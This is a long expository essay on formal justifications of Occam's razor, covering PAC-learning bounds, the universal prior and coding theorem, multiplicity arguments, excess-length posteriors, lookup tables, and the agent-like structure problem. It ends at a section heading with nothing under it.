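Huemer finds another defence of simplicity more promising. Some parabola passes as close as we like to any three points with different x-values, so the parabolic model was bound to fit three measurements. A line fits only if the points line up, so when they do, the linear model has passed a test that it could have failed. In a simpler case, one model allows two equally likely outcomes and another allows four equally likely ones. If an outcome that both allow occurs, the first model gave it probability ½ and the second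 ¼, so the odds of the first model against the second double.

Huemer applies the idea to Leverrier, who explained irregularities in the orbit of Uranus by proposing a single new planet, Neptune. Leverrier could adjust the planet's mass and orbit to suit the observations. With 83 new planets, he could have made 166 such adjustments and fitted far more possible observations.

This defence still needs a prior to reach a posterior, though the prior needn't favour the simple model. Learning theory, the mathematical study of when a rule can be learned from examples, does not use a prior. Its framework is *probably approximately correct* (PAC) learning, which Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984. A learner sees cases drawn independently from a fixed source, each with the correct yes-or-no answer, and looks in a fixed set of rules for one that answers every case correctly. The aim is to find a rule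 that will rarely be wrong about new cases from the same source.

Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues (1987), in *Occam's razor*, showed that a learner can achieve this by finding a nearly shortest rule that fits the examples. The textbook chapter *Occam's Razor* by Kearns and Vazirani (1994) gives a short proof. Call a rule bad if it gives the wrong answer in more than a fraction ε of cases. A bad rule answers one random case correctly with probability less than 1 − ε, and m independent cases with probability less than (1 − ε)^m. The chance that *at least one* of several events happens is never more than the sum of their chances, a fact known as the union bound. If the set contains N rules, the chance that any bad rule fits all m examples is therefore at most

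N × (1 − ε)^m.

To keep this chance below some accepted risk δ, we can use the fact that 1 − ε is at most e^−ε. It is then enough to have

m ≥ (ln N + ln(1/δ)) / ε

examples, where ln is the natural logarithm. Take all 2^100 rules with 100-bit descriptions, an error rate of 5 per cent and a risk of 1 per cent. The logarithms are 69.3 and 4.6, and their sum divided by 0.05 is about 1,480. With that many examples, a given bad rule has a chance of at most about one in 10^33 of fitting them all, which is small enough to make up for the 10^30 or so rules that might be bad.

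Each further bit of description doubles the number of possible rules but adds only about 14 to the number of examples needed. For 1,000-bit rules, the formula gives about 14,000 examples. The bound therefore depends on how long the descriptions are relative to the amount of data. A learner can always fit the examples by storing them in a table, but the table grows as fast as the data, and Kearns and Vazirani would not expect it to have any predictive power. The bound can no longer guarantee an error rate of 5 per cent if the rules may use more than about 7 bits for every 100 examples.

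A 100-bit rule that fits 1,480 examples compresses 1,480 yes-or-no answers into 100 bits. The 2^100 possible rules of that length can produce only a tiny share of the 2^1480 possible patterns of answers, so a fit is very unlikely to be luck.

The guarantee holds only if the examples are free of errors, independent, and from the same source as the cases to be predicted. It also applies to the procedure before any data arrive, so a rule that has fitted the examples is not necessarily good with probability 99 per cent. If every rule in the set is bad, the chance that any of them fits the examples is at most 1 per cent, but any rule that does fit will have done so by chance.

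### Do the rules have to be short?

The proof uses the number of rules but not their length, an objection the statistician Cosma Shalizi raises in *"Occam"-style Bounds for Long Programs* (2010). His example starts with a numbered list of all possible rules and keeps only those whose number has the form m^(m^m), where m is a prime no greater than the number of examples. With 1,000 examples there are 168 such rules. The third is number 5^3125, which takes more than 7,000 bits to write, and the fourth takes more than two million. Yet if one of the 168 fits all 1,000 examples, the union bound applies just as it does to short rules. For a fixed set of 168 rules, about 195 examples meet the 5 per cent and 1 per cent standards.

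Each of these rules has a short description in a language with exponents, because the expression m^(m^m) is itself short. But the bound doesn't depend on this. It would be the same for 168 rules of a million bits each, drawn at random before seeing any data, and almost certainly none of those would have a short description.

Shalizi also objects that predictive success does not establish truth, since a model known to be false sometimes predicts better than the correct one would. He thinks a defence of Occam's razor should explain why choosing the simplest theory leads to the truth more reliably than, for example, choosing the theory whose statement has the fewest *e*'s. The bound would apply to that method too if it chose from a small enough set of theories.

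If only the size of the set counts, simplicity may be a property of sets of rules rather than of single rules. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) takes this view and gives a qualified justification of the razor for classes of hypotheses. On this view, a 20-bit rule gets no better guarantee than a 100-bit rule if the learner was searching through both kinds from the start.

Daniel Herrmann turned the objection into a theorem in *PAC Learning and Occam's Razor* (2020). He proves a result much like that of Blumer and colleagues which, read in the same way, would justify an "Anti-Occam's Razor" that favours complex hypotheses. His learner considers the most complex rules in a finite set instead of an equal number of the simplest, so the union bound gives the same bound on the number of examples needed. Herrmann concludes that learning depends on restricting the set of rules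 while still being sure of finding one that is approximately correct. He argues that this requires an unstated assumption that the rules in the full set resemble one another closely enough for a restricted set to contain a good one.

Zaman Keinath-Esmail and Ard Louis dispute this in their 2025 preprint, *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms*, pointing out that there is usually no most complex rule. Even a finite set of rules can have infinitely many descriptions, because the same rule can always be written at greater length. Keeping only the shortest description of each rule would remove the duplicates, but for some kinds of rule there is no known efficient way to find the shortest description.

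Their more important point is that a learner who starts with the shortest rules and gradually raises the limit will eventually reach any correct rule that has a finite description. A learner can't work down from the longest rules in the same way. Shalizi's prime-numbered rules would be useful only to someone who already knew that the correct rule was among them. Keinath-Esmail and Louis therefore argue that a learner who restricts the set of rules by length doesn't need Herrmann's assumption of similarity, while one who restricts it in some other way needs either that assumption or special knowledge.

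They also consider a learner who somehow knows a minimum length for the correct rule and considers only longer rules. Suppose each mushroom is described by 20 yes-or-no features. There are about a million possible mushrooms and 2^1,048,576 ways to sort them into edible and poisonous. Removing the rules with descriptions of 100 bits or less barely changes that number, and the formula then gives about 14.5 million examples, many times the number of possible mushrooms. If the learner instead considers only rules that require some features, forbid others and ignore the rest, there are 3^20 rules, and about 530 examples are enough.

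This is a good answer to the Anti-Occam theorem as a recipe for learning, but it doesn't restore the claim that simple rules are more likely to be true. Keinath-Esmail and Louis agree with Herrmann on that. They describe the preference for short rules as a practical way to organise a search, and say that any other quantity with discrete values and a fixed minimum could in principle replace length. They quote Judea Pearl's 1978 remark that "no logical argument can possibly connect simplicity with credibility". In a later comment on the exchange, Shalizi sympathises with much of the reply but thinks that Herrmann's algorithms are well defined. He says that both Herrmann's algorithms and the original ones depend on how the rules are written.

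Board and Pitt, in *On the necessity of Occam algorithms* (1990), proved a partial converse to the 1987 theorem. For many natural classes of rules, if any efficient PAC method can learn the class, then some efficient method can learn it by finding short rules that fit the data. Keinath-Esmail and Louis see this result, too, as practical, because it shows that searching for short rules will work for those classes, but not that it works better than other methods.

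Raising the limit step by step also brings back something like a prior. A learner who may stop at any length has to divide the accepted risk of 1 per cent among the lengths in advance. If length n gets a share of 1/(n(n + 1)), a 20-bit rule must fit about 490 examples before the learner can accept it, and a 100-bit rule about 1,660. Like prior probabilities, these shares must add up to at most 1 and the learner is free to choose them, though they express no belief about which rule is correct. A learner who reserved half of the risk for one particular million-bit rule could accept that rule once it had fitted only 106 examples.

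## Does choosing programs uniformly at random already favour simple behaviour?

A uniform prior over strings gives a short string no advantage over a long one, but it can still favour simple behaviour. Many different programs may do the same thing, and if a behaviour needs only a short program, more of the string can vary without changing that behaviour. The advantage appears in the probability of an output, which is the total probability of all the programs that produce it, rather than in the probability of any particular program.

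### Counting the versions of a program

Suppose a machine has four programs: 0 prints "north", 10 prints "east", 110 prints "south" and 111 prints "west". The machine stops reading when a program is complete, so any further bits have no effect. Now feed it a ten-bit string chosen uniformly at random. Of the 1,024 possible strings, 512 begin with 0 and print "north", 256 print "east", and 128 each print "south" and "west". "North" is therefore four times as probable as "west", although every string is equally probable.

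The number of different specifications that produce the same behaviour is its *multiplicity*. A program of l bits that marks its own end leaves L − l bits free in a string of L bits. Those bits can hold any text, so the program has

2^(L − l)

versions of total length L. A program of 1,000 bits has 2^(L − 1,000) versions, and a program of 1,010 bits has 2^(L − 1,010). The ratio is 2^10, or 1,024 to 1, whatever the value of L, as long as both programs fit.

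A string that prints "north" is as long as one that prints "west", so this count does not make short strings more likely. The strings differ in how many bits the machine ignores, which is nine for "north" and seven for "west".

The ratio of 1,024 to 1 compares two programs, but several programs can produce the same behaviour. If 5,000 different programs of 1,010 bits all printed the same thing, together they would have more versions than a single program of 1,000 bits. To extend the ratio to behaviours, we need a limit on how many programs can produce a complicated behaviour.

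### The universal prior

A program of l bits begins a fraction 2^(−l) of all L-bit strings. The fraction of strings that print x is therefore the sum of these shares over all programs for x that fit into L bits. As L grows, the fraction approaches

m(x) = the sum of 2^(−length of p) over all self-ending programs p that print x.

This is the *universal prior*. Its total over all outputs is at most 1 by Kraft's inequality, and strictly less than 1 because some random strings begin with a program that never halts. The weight 2^(−l) is the fraction of equally likely strings that begin with a given program of length l, not an added penalty on long programs. *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* similarly starts from the probability of sampling a hypothesis rather than from the length of its shortest description.

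The toy language with a stop symbol shows how the sum works. Each of its four symbols takes two bits. The output aa has two six-bit programs, one that writes a twice and one that writes a and doubles it. Either program may also begin with any number of D's, which change nothing because there is no output yet to double. The weights of all these programs add up to 1/24, whereas a single six-bit program contributes only 1/64. The output ab has only one six-bit program, which may also begin with D's, so its total is 1/48. It is half as probable as aa, although the shortest programs for the two outputs are equally long.

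### The coding theorem

A similar difference can arise between longer strings. Bédard imagines a string of 50 bits with three programs of the minimum length and four that are one bit longer. Together, these make the string at least five times as probable as a single shortest program would. As strings get longer, one might expect such factors to grow without limit.

In some languages, the programs that print a given output have far more weight together than the shortest one has alone. Suppose a program consists of k 1s, a 0, and then k − 1 further bits that the machine reads but ignores, and it prints the number k. Every program for k has 2k bits, and there are 2^(k−1) of them, so their total weight is 2^(−k−1). For k = 100, this is 2^99 times the weight of any single program. In such a language, the length of the shortest program is a very poor guide to how often an output appears.

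The *coding theorem*, which Leonid Levin proved in the 1970s, rules this out for universal machines. It says that

K(x) = −log2 m(x) + O(1),

where O(1) is an amount that stays below some fixed number of bits for every x. In other words, the total weight of all programs for x is at most a constant times the weight of the shortest one. The constant depends only on the choice of universal machine, as *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) notes. Chaitin reached the result independently, according to *Algorithmic Theories of Everything*.

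The theorem holds because only a few outputs can have very many programs. Suppose 2^900 programs of 1,000 bits all print x. There are at most 2^1000 programs of that length, so at most 2^100 outputs can have as many as x does. A fixed procedure can list these outputs by running all 1,000-bit programs in parallel and adding each output once 2^900 programs have printed it. The position of x on the list takes about 100 bits. These bits, the numbers 1,000 and 900, and the listing procedure together form a program for x, which is far shorter than 1,000 bits if the procedure is short. *A Geometric Coding Theorem* (Banerjee, 2026) gives the general rule: if k programs of n bits print x, then a program of n − log2 k + O(1) bits prints it too. Gács explains that an output that is probable because it has many long descriptions must also have a short one.

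In the simple version of the argument, the program must include the numbers 1,000 and 900, and the number of bits needed to write such numbers grows slowly with their size. Bédard's proof avoids these extra bits. It runs all programs in parallel and keeps a running total of the weight found for each output. Whenever the total for x reaches a new level 2^(−i), the procedure reserves a codeword of i + 1 bits for x. For example, a string printed by a 5-bit program gets a 6-bit codeword. The codewords for x all have different lengths, so their combined share of the unit interval is less than twice the share of the shortest, and therefore no more than m(x). These shares add up to at most 1 over all outputs, so there is room for every codeword. Given a codeword, a fixed program can repeat the procedure until it reaches that codeword and then print its output. The shortest codeword for x is at most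 two bits longer than −log2 m(x), so K(x) exceeds −log2 m(x) by no more than a constant.

The theorem also holds for programs that describe x indirectly. Banerjee considers programs that describe a way of rearranging all binary strings, and takes such a program to stand for x if x is the only string that stays in place. If one program can construct such a rearrangement for every x, choosing randomly among these descriptions gives each x the same probability as the universal prior, up to a constant factor, because translating between these programs and ones that print x adds only a fixed number of bits.

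The constant limits what we can conclude about behaviours from the ratio of 1,024 to 1. If the theorem's constant were 100 bits, the theorem would not guarantee that an output with a complexity of 1,000 bits was more probable than one with a complexity of 1,010 bits, but it would guarantee that the same output was at least 2^900 times as probable as one with a complexity of 2,000 bits.

### From outputs to predictions

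Hutter (2010), in *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)*, uses multiplicity to argue that the simplest theory is most likely to predict correctly. Following the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, he assumes that every computable universe exists. He also assumes that, before we make any observations, we are equally likely to be in the universe generated by any program, which he calls the *universal self-sampling assumption*. No uniform distribution covers infinitely many programs, so he considers programs of at most L bits and lets L grow without limit. To simplify the argument, he also supposes that observers see their whole universe, written as a string of bits.

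Let u be the string observed so far. Our universe's program must print u and then continue in some way. If the shortest such program has l bits, adding unread text to it gives about 2^(L−l) programs consistent with the observations. Hutter then uses the idea behind the coding theorem to argue that there can't be many more. If there were, one would have to be shorter than l bits, but l is the length of the shortest. The total is therefore about 2^(L−l).

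The same count works for any particular continuation v. If the shortest program that prints u followed by v has l′ bits, about 2^(L−l′) programs do so. The probability of v, given u, is the ratio of the two counts:

2^(L−l′) / 2^(L−l) = 2^(−(l′−l)).

The probability of a continuation no longer depends on L, and it halves with each extra bit the continuation needs. The most probable continuation is approximately the one that the shortest consistent program produces, which is Hutter's version of Occam's razor.

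Suppose the observations consist of 837,204 1s. A program that prints 1s forever fits them, and so does one that prints 837,204 1s and then switches to 0s. The second program must contain the number of 1s or a way to compute it. If this makes it 25 bits longer, programs that continue with 1s outnumber those that switch at this point by about 34 million to one, up to a constant factor. A switch at any other particular point is improbable for the same reason, but the chance of a switch at some later time is the sum of the probabilities of infinitely many switching points.

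Hutter emphasises that the assumption contains no preference for simple programs. Most consistent programs have close to L bits, so he describes the uniform draw as "a huge bias towards large models". The distribution doesn't have to be exactly uniform. One can also draw a length first and then choose uniformly among the strings of that length, provided the probabilities of the lengths fall more slowly than exponentially. For example, if each length n has probability 1/(n(n + 1)), the versions of a 1,000-bit program are about 1,034 times as probable as those of a 1,010-bit program, compared with 1,024 times under the uniform draw.

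The argument is less exact for continuing histories than for outputs that end. *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* reports that Gács disproved Levin's conjecture that the coding theorem holds equally tightly for machines that may print forever. Hutter accepts that for some observations the approximation is accurate only to within a logarithmic term. He also warns that nearly 2^(L−l) consistent programs make completely different predictions from the shortest one. Relying on the shortest program alone could in theory be misleading, so he suggests keeping every consistent program and weighting each by its length.

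### Grouping strings by what an observer can tell apart

Hutter needs a universal machine to turn programs into universes. Standish (2018), in *Why Occam's Razor*, replaces the machine with an observer. He starts from a uniform distribution over all infinite bit strings and treats an observer as a rule that reads a string and attaches a meaning to it. The observer has to reach a meaning in finite time, so it reads only finitely many bits. Standish calls the rest "don't care" bits.

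All strings that the observer gives the same meaning form a group. If the observer settles on a meaning after three bits, the group contains every string that begins with those bits, which is one eighth of all strings. If the meaning takes 100 bits to recognise, the group's share is 2^(−100), unless other beginnings lead to the same meaning. In general, the share is the sum of 2^(−n) over all beginnings that lead to the meaning, where n is the beginning's length in bits. If the observer is a universal prefix-free machine, this sum is the meaning's probability under the universal prior.

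Standish uses the result to answer an old objection to the idea that every possible universe exists. The objection is that there seem to be far more ways for a universe to become chaotic than to stay orderly, so we should expect ours to suddenly fall apart. Standish replies that a chaotic event needs a very long description. A description of air molecules coming together as a fire-breathing dragon, for instance, would have to specify the states of some 10^30 molecules, so the corresponding group of strings is extremely small. He concludes that we should expect to live in one of the simplest universes that can contain observers.

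But the conclusion depends on how the observer reads. An observer who always reads 100 bits and gives each of the 2^100 possible beginnings a different meaning will find all meanings equally probable. Simple meanings are more probable only if the observer can recognise some meanings from fewer bits than others, or treats many different beginnings as the same. Standish also defines the complexity of a description as −log2 of the probability of its meaning, so simple meanings are probable by definition. The claim becomes informative when the observer is a universal machine, because the coding theorem then relates this complexity to the length of the shortest program.

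Standish also requires observers to be robust, so that small errors in a string do not usually change its meaning. Ordinary computers are quite different, since changing one bit of a Turing machine's input typically produces a very different result. An artificial neural network, however, can still classify a noisy image. Robustness makes the groups of strings with the same meaning larger, but it also makes the observer less like the universal machine for which the coding theorem holds.

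### A vote among models of equal size

Leuenberger (2025), in *General Mathematical Proof of Occam's Razor*, considers Hutter's assumption about a multiverse too strong and counts scientific models instead. He reasons that any reproducible model amounts to a set of instructions a computer could follow. In what he calls a "democracy" of models, every program of the same large size n that fits the past observations gets one vote on what will happen next, and smaller models get none.

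Leuenberger also objects to deriving Occam's razor directly from the coding theorem. If a machine reads only the first part of a string, only that part is a model. Strings that differ only in their unread bits are copies of the same model, and there is no obvious reason to give each copy an equal probability. He therefore counts only self-ending programs of exactly n bits, which the machine reads to the end.

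To show that simple outputs still win, he builds programs from four parts: a fixed instruction, the shortest program for the output x, the shortest program for the number n, and some filler. The instruction makes the machine read exactly n bits and print x whatever the filler contains. The filler can therefore vary freely, and the number of programs for x is about

2^(n − K(x) − K(n)).

The term K(n) is the number of bits needed to mark where the program ends. It is the same for every output, so it cancels when we compare two predictions. If one prediction needs 30 fewer bits than another, about 2^30 (a billion) times as many programs should produce it. Leuenberger gets the same ratio for models that use random numbers.

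To prove that there are not many more programs than this, he also has to assume that the number n is *neutral*, meaning that it contains no information about either prediction. Otherwise someone could choose an n whose binary digits spelled out a complicated prediction, and every program of that size could obtain the prediction from its own length.

This answers the objection about unread bits only formally. The machine now reads the filler but still ignores its content, so two programs that differ only in their filler are hardly different scientific models. A better answer is to let the spare bits determine what happens long after the prediction. The programs then describe different histories that agree on the past and on the next observation. A prediction that needs fewer bits leaves more for the later history, so more of these histories contain it, though the ratio is less exact.

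The constants are a more serious difficulty because Leuenberger expects them to be in the hundreds of bits, and the theorem then cannot settle a comparison between predictions that differ by 30 bits. He proposes to ignore the unknown deviations by assuming that they have the same probability distribution for both predictions. He tests this on an example in which each deviation is equally likely to be −100 or +100 bits. In a quarter of cases, the more complex prediction gets 2^170 times as many votes as the simpler one, despite the simpler one's 30-bit advantage. Leuenberger replies, correctly, that this does not make the complex prediction probable, because other predictions may have most of the votes. But if the two predictions are the only serious candidates, the complex one wins in a quarter of cases. The figure of a billion to one therefore depends on his assumption about the deviations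 and on the presence of other candidates, as well as on the theorem.

### Does the universal prior count simplicity twice?

In the 2025 discussion *Does the Solomonoff Prior Double-Count Simplicity?*, Lucius Bushnaq asked whether the universal prior needs to give short programs extra weight if a uniform draw already favours simple behaviour. He was thinking partly of neural networks, where a uniform prior over the weights can favour simple functions because many weight settings implement them.

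Bushnaq considers a 1,000-bit program that predicts a video of a whirlpool. Padding it to 2,000 bits with dead code, which never runs, yields nearly 2^1000 different programs that make the same prediction. A rival program that needs all 2,000 bits has no such copies at that length. The whirlpool program thus seems to have an advantage of about 2^1000 before any weighting by 2^(−l). Bushnaq suggests that giving equal probability to all programs below some enormous cutoff, such as 10^90 bytes, would produce almost the same predictions as the universal prior.

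The shorter program keeps its advantage even if dead code is added to the rival program too, because under a common length cutoff it has room for more dead code. One reply in the discussion had argued that "the net effect is a wash". If the cutoff is L bits, the 1,000-bit program has about 2^(L−1,000) versions at that length and the 2,000-bit program has about 2^(L−2,000), because any marker that separates the dead code from the rest adds about the same length to both. The shorter program therefore has about 2^1000 times as many versions.

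The person who made this objection then pointed out that the universal prior has no upper limit on program length, so each program has infinitely many versions, and we can pair the two programs' versions by giving both the same dead code. But this pairs versions of different total lengths, and it doesn't determine a ratio of probabilities. If we limited the amount of dead code instead of the total length, the two programs would have equally many versions and the advantage would disappear. The result therefore depends on comparing programs of the same total length.

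The universal prior gives each padded version of a program less weight than the original, so it doesn't count simplicity twice. The original has weight 2^(−1,000). If separating the dead code from the rest takes g bits, the nearly 2^1,000 padded versions together add only 2^(−1,000−g). With g = 20, they increase the total by about one part in a million. Counting equally likely padded strings is equivalent to weighting each unpadded program of length l by 2^(−l).

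Favouring short lengths and also ignoring unread bits would count simplicity twice. If someone chooses a length n with probability 2^(−n), draws a string of that length uniformly and ignores any unread bits, the strings that begin with a particular 1,000-bit program are together about a million times as probable as those that begin with a particular 1,010-bit program, instead of 1,024 times.

### What the count requires

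Multiplicity favours simple behaviour only if the language allows text that doesn't affect that behaviour. The original toy language, which has no stop symbol, allows very little. The output ab needs two symbols and abbaba needs six. Among the 729 strings of six symbols, exactly one prints ab, by starting with four D's, and exactly one prints abbaba, so the simpler output has no advantage. If we add a stop symbol and allow anything after it, 341 of the 16,384 strings of seven symbols print ab, and still only one prints abbaba. Universal languages always allow text that has no effect, because a fixed instruction can make the machine skip a stated number of bits.

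The count also needs a common cutoff, or a limit in which the cutoff grows for all programs together.

The argument also requires a reason to draw *programs*, rather than outputs, uniformly. If coin tosses really do fill a computer's memory, the count describes what the computer is likely to do. But someone trying to predict the world could just as well treat all outputs as equally likely. Vitányi compares the two cases. Suppose a program of 1,000 bits prints the first million bits of the list of all binary strings. A computer that runs a program written by coin tosses will print this sequence with probability at least 2^(−1,000), whereas coin tosses that write the output directly will produce it with probability 2^(−1,000,000).

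Under a uniform distribution over outputs, the past gives no information about the future, and every method of prediction does equally well on average. Hutter considers this case irrelevant because he thinks assuming that the world has some computable structure is at least as safe as assuming that classical logic is a good guide to it. That is a reason to reject a uniform distribution over outputs, but it doesn't single out a uniform distribution over programs, because many other priors also make structured worlds more probable than uniformly random outputs would.

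Sterkenburg's *Solomonoff Induction* (2026) describes the standard Bayesian view that every prior expresses assumptions which work in some circumstances and fail in others. It also presents a result that makes the exact prior weights less important. Suppose a forecaster combines a list of prediction methods, gives each a positive starting weight, and updates the weights by Bayes' rule. The loss on each forecast is −log2 of the probability given to what actually happened. Over a sequence of any length, the forecaster's total loss exceeds that of any method on the list by at most −log2 w, where w is that method's starting weight. For a starting weight of one in a million, this is about 20 bits. The guarantee holds for any positive weights that sum to at most 1, whether or not they favour short programs, but it is useful only if the list includes a good method.

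*Solomonoff Prediction and Occam's Razor* (2022) reaches a related conclusion about the universal prior. It recasts the argument from Solomonoff's theory to Occam's razor in Bayesian terms and finds that the argument does not justify the razor. It concludes that the apparent preference for simplicity is better understood as an assumption of effectiveness, meaning computability.

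## Given what a system does, how likely is a longer program behind it?

The universal prior gives each output a probability before we observe anything. After we observe an output, Bayes' rule gives a probability for each program that could have produced it. Here, *behaviour* means what a system outputs, and *structure* means the program or mechanism that produces the output.

A program that prints x predicts x with certainty, and every other program rules x out. The posterior of a program p that prints x is therefore its own weight divided by the total weight of all programs that print x:

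P(p given x) = 2^(−length of p) / m(x).

The *excess length* of a program is the number of bits by which it exceeds the shortest program with the same output. The total m(x) includes the shortest program's probability, 2^(−K(x)), so any single program with k excess bits has a posterior of at most 2^(−k). With 20 excess bits, this is less than one in a million on any universal machine.

This limit applies to one program at a time. There may be a great many longer programs, and together they could still be probable.

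### The excess-length theorem

An appendix to *The Algorithmic Regulator* states a theorem about all the longer programs together. It starts by counting. Each b-bit program that prints x contributes 2^(−b) to m(x), and by the coding theorem m(x) is at most some constant C times 2^(−K(x)). The number of b-bit programs that print x is therefore at most

C × 2^(b − K(x)),

which means at most C × 2^k programs with exactly k excess bits. According to the theorem, the probability of exactly k excess bits under the universal prior is at most C × 2^(−k). Adding up the limits for k, k + 1, k + 2 and so on doubles this, so the probability of k *or more* excess bits would be at most

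2C × 2^(−k).

For k = 20, the limit is 1 in 524,288 if C is 1, and 1 in 512 if C is 2^10. If C is 2^20, the limit is above 1 and therefore uninformative. The larger C is, the larger k must be before the bound becomes useful, and the size of C depends on the description language.

The count is correct, but the proof printed in October 2025 does not derive the theorem from it. There may be C × 2^k programs with k excess bits, each with a posterior of up to 2^(−k), so the bound on their total posterior is C. This bound doesn't shrink as k grows, because each extra bit can double the number of programs while halving the maximum posterior of each.

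In some languages the probability does fall as stated in the theorem. In the toy language with a stop symbol, the only longer programs for aa begin with useless D's, each two bits long. The two shortest programs together have three quarters of the posterior. Programs with at least two excess bits have a quarter, and programs with at least four have a sixteenth. The decline is steep because there is only one way to add a given number of D's.

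A universal machine allows far more filler. A program can tell it to skip the next n bits and then run the shortest program for x. If the instruction takes 20 bits, and writing n = 1,000 in a form that marks its own end takes another 20, each such program has 1,040 excess bits. But the skipped text can be anything, so there are 2^1,000 of these programs, and together they weigh 2^(−40) as much as the shortest program, about a trillionth. With C = 2^10, their share of the posterior is at least 2^(−50), whereas the theorem's upper bound is 2^(−1,029). A larger C would not make the theorem true, because n can be as large as we like. Skipping a million bits takes only about 20 more bits of instructions, so the combined share of these programs falls roughly as 1/n² rather than as 2^(−n).

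The theorem does hold for a steeper prior that gives each program of length n the weight 2^(−2n). Relative to the shortest program, each program with k excess bits then weighs 2^(−2k), so C × 2^k of them together weigh at most C × 2^(−k), as the theorem requires. The figures of 1 in 524,288 and 1 in 512 are right for that prior. But it halves a program's weight twice for each extra bit, and counting strings gives no reason to adopt it.

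For the universal prior, two weaker results hold. No single program with k excess bits has a posterior above 2^(−k), and the shortest program has a posterior of at least 1/C. If C is 2^10, the second result guarantees the shortest program a posterior of only about 0.1 per cent. That is far higher than the posterior of any single program a hundred bits longer, but it does not show that the shortest program is probably the one behind the system's behaviour.

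### The same predictions from much longer programs

The uniform prior with a cutoff implies a very different length. Suppose the shortest program for some behaviour has 1,000 bits, the cutoff is a million bits, and any text may follow the end of the program. Every version is equally probable, and almost all versions are close to a million bits long, so someone who adopts this prior should be practically certain that the string behind the behaviour has more than 998,000 excess bits.

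Yet as Hutter notes, in the limit of a large cutoff, this prior gives the same predictions as the universal prior about what a system will do next. So although the two priors assign different probabilities to the length of the system's program, watching the system for longer can't show which is right.

They differ only in text the machine never reads, so the length of the whole string doesn't reliably indicate how much hidden structure a system has.

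### Can inert text be banned?

A prefix-free code rules out adding text after the end of a program, but a program can still contain text that the machine skips.

A ban on text that never runs would be hard to enforce, since no general procedure can decide for every program whether a given line will ever run. It would also allow instructions that run without any effect. *The Algorithmic Regulator* describes a program that computes a quantity u and, in its last line, multiplies u by a signal from outside. If the signal is 0, the output is a row of zeros, however elaborate the calculation of u. The calculation is working structure, since the machine carries it out at every step, but it has no effect on the behaviour.

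Instead of "skip the next n bits", a program can contain the instruction "run the next n bits as a program for a thousand steps and multiply the result by 0". This instruction is somewhat longer, but the number of different mechanisms that could fill those n bits still grows exponentially with n. So the universal prior does not make it exponentially improbable that *some* mechanism of a thousand bits or more is running behind the output without affecting it.

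The probability of a particular hidden mechanism, however, depends on the length of its shortest description. Suppose someone claims that the program also simulates a weather system with certain exact rules, whose shortest description takes 1,000 bits. All the programs that carry this simulation in a marked place have a combined share of 2^(−1,000), up to a constant factor. Padding does not make the claim more likely, because programs without the simulation can have just as much padding. A hidden process that computes the digits of π forever adds only as many bits as a program for π.

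One could go further and allow only the shortest program for each output, which rules out excess length by definition. But under a uniform prior with a length cutoff, each output then has exactly one program, so simple behaviour loses the advantage of being produced by more programs. Under the universal prior it keeps an advantage, because shorter programs get more weight. Deriving a preference for simple behaviour from a uniform draw therefore requires allowing inert text, which implies that the program is probably very long.

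### Lookup tables

Some long programs have no padding. A *lookup table* stores every answer in advance, and the program only has to find the right row. A table for adding two 16-bit numbers needs a row for each of the 2^32 pairs. If the rows are in a fixed order, each row's position identifies its pair, so the table only needs to store the sums. Each sum takes up to 17 bits, which brings the table to about 73 billion bits, or nine gigabytes.

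| Bits in each number | Rows in the table | Bits per row | Length of the table in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 | 3 | 48 |
| 4 | 256 | 5 | 1,280 |
| 8 | 65,536 | 9 | 589,824 |
| 16 | 4,294,967,296 | 17 | about 73 billion |

A program that adds digit by digit and carries has the same length whatever the size of the numbers, apart from the few bits that state the size. Suppose it takes 1,000 bits. A table of all the sums is much shorter than this program for 2-bit numbers, slightly longer for 4-bit numbers, and about 73 billion bits longer for 16-bit numbers. Under the universal prior, the posterior probability of the 16-bit table is then at most about 2^(−73 billion).

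The number of possible tables does not make up for this, because every row has to be right. The number of possible fillers did make up for it with skipped text, which can be anything. Suppose the table stores each pair next to its sum, so the rows can be in any order. It now has about 210 billion bits, and there are about 2^(131 billion) ways to order the rows. All these tables together have a weight of about 2^(−79 billion).

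The argument applies only to tables that someone has written out in full. A short program can fill a table by adding when it starts up, then look up every answer from then on. Its description is hardly longer than that of an ordinary adding program.

In small domains the argument favours the table. *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (2025) similarly considers it plausible for a system that chooses actions to use a table of memorised responses only in relatively simple environments. It adds that a table works poorly for new situations or goals.

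### The agent-like structure problem

A thermostat, a chess program and a person all bring about particular results, but they may do so in very different ways. The *agent-like structure problem* is the question of when agent-like behaviour implies agent-like structure. Scott Garrabrant raised it in 2019 on the online forum LessWrong. According to the forum's topic page, *Agent-Structure Problem*, this structure usually involves some search procedure. In *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem*, John Wentworth (2022) takes up one version of the question, asking whether a system that steers distant parts of the world into a small share of their possible states must contain a model of the world and a search process.

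*Agent structure problem*, a page by the research group Dovetail, calls the problem a "pre-formal conjecture". Dovetail is interested in it because of AI safety. If the conjecture is mostly true, one could tell from an AI system's performance at least how agent-like it is inside. If it is false, some systems might perform reliably in many environments without being agents, and Dovetail expects those to be less dangerous.

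In *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem*, Alex Altair (2024) describes what a theorem might look like. He divides a system into an environment and a *policy*, his neutral word for anything that may or may not be an agent. At each step the policy receives an observation, updates its memory and returns an action. He then imagines running every policy in a wide range of environments for some length of time, scoring the results and keeping only the policies that score highly. The environments have to be varied because, if they were all mazes without loops, a policy that nobody would call an agent could always succeed by following the rule "stay against the left wall".

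A high score does not exclude lookup tables, because a table could list the same actions as any successful policy. Altair therefore also removes every policy whose description exceeds a certain length. A table needs a row for each possible sequence of observations. Even with two possible observations at each step, there are 2^100 sequences of 100 steps, so the table soon exceeds the limit as the number of steps grows. But the limit must be high enough to allow at least one real agent, since a ten-line program has limited abilities.

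Altair's working hypothesis is that agent structure has three parts: a model of the world that changes with experience, a planning module that uses the model to predict the results of possible actions, and a representation of values that selects among those results. He hopes for a formula that gives the minimum amount of agent structure a policy must have, based on its length, running time and performance. He says this is not even a conjecture yet, because most of the terms, including "amount of agent structure", are undefined.

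Altair excludes long programs with a length limit, whereas other arguments use a prior to make them improbable. Applying his limit in practice requires knowing how long the program is, which its behaviour does not reveal.

### Ruling out a table by its size

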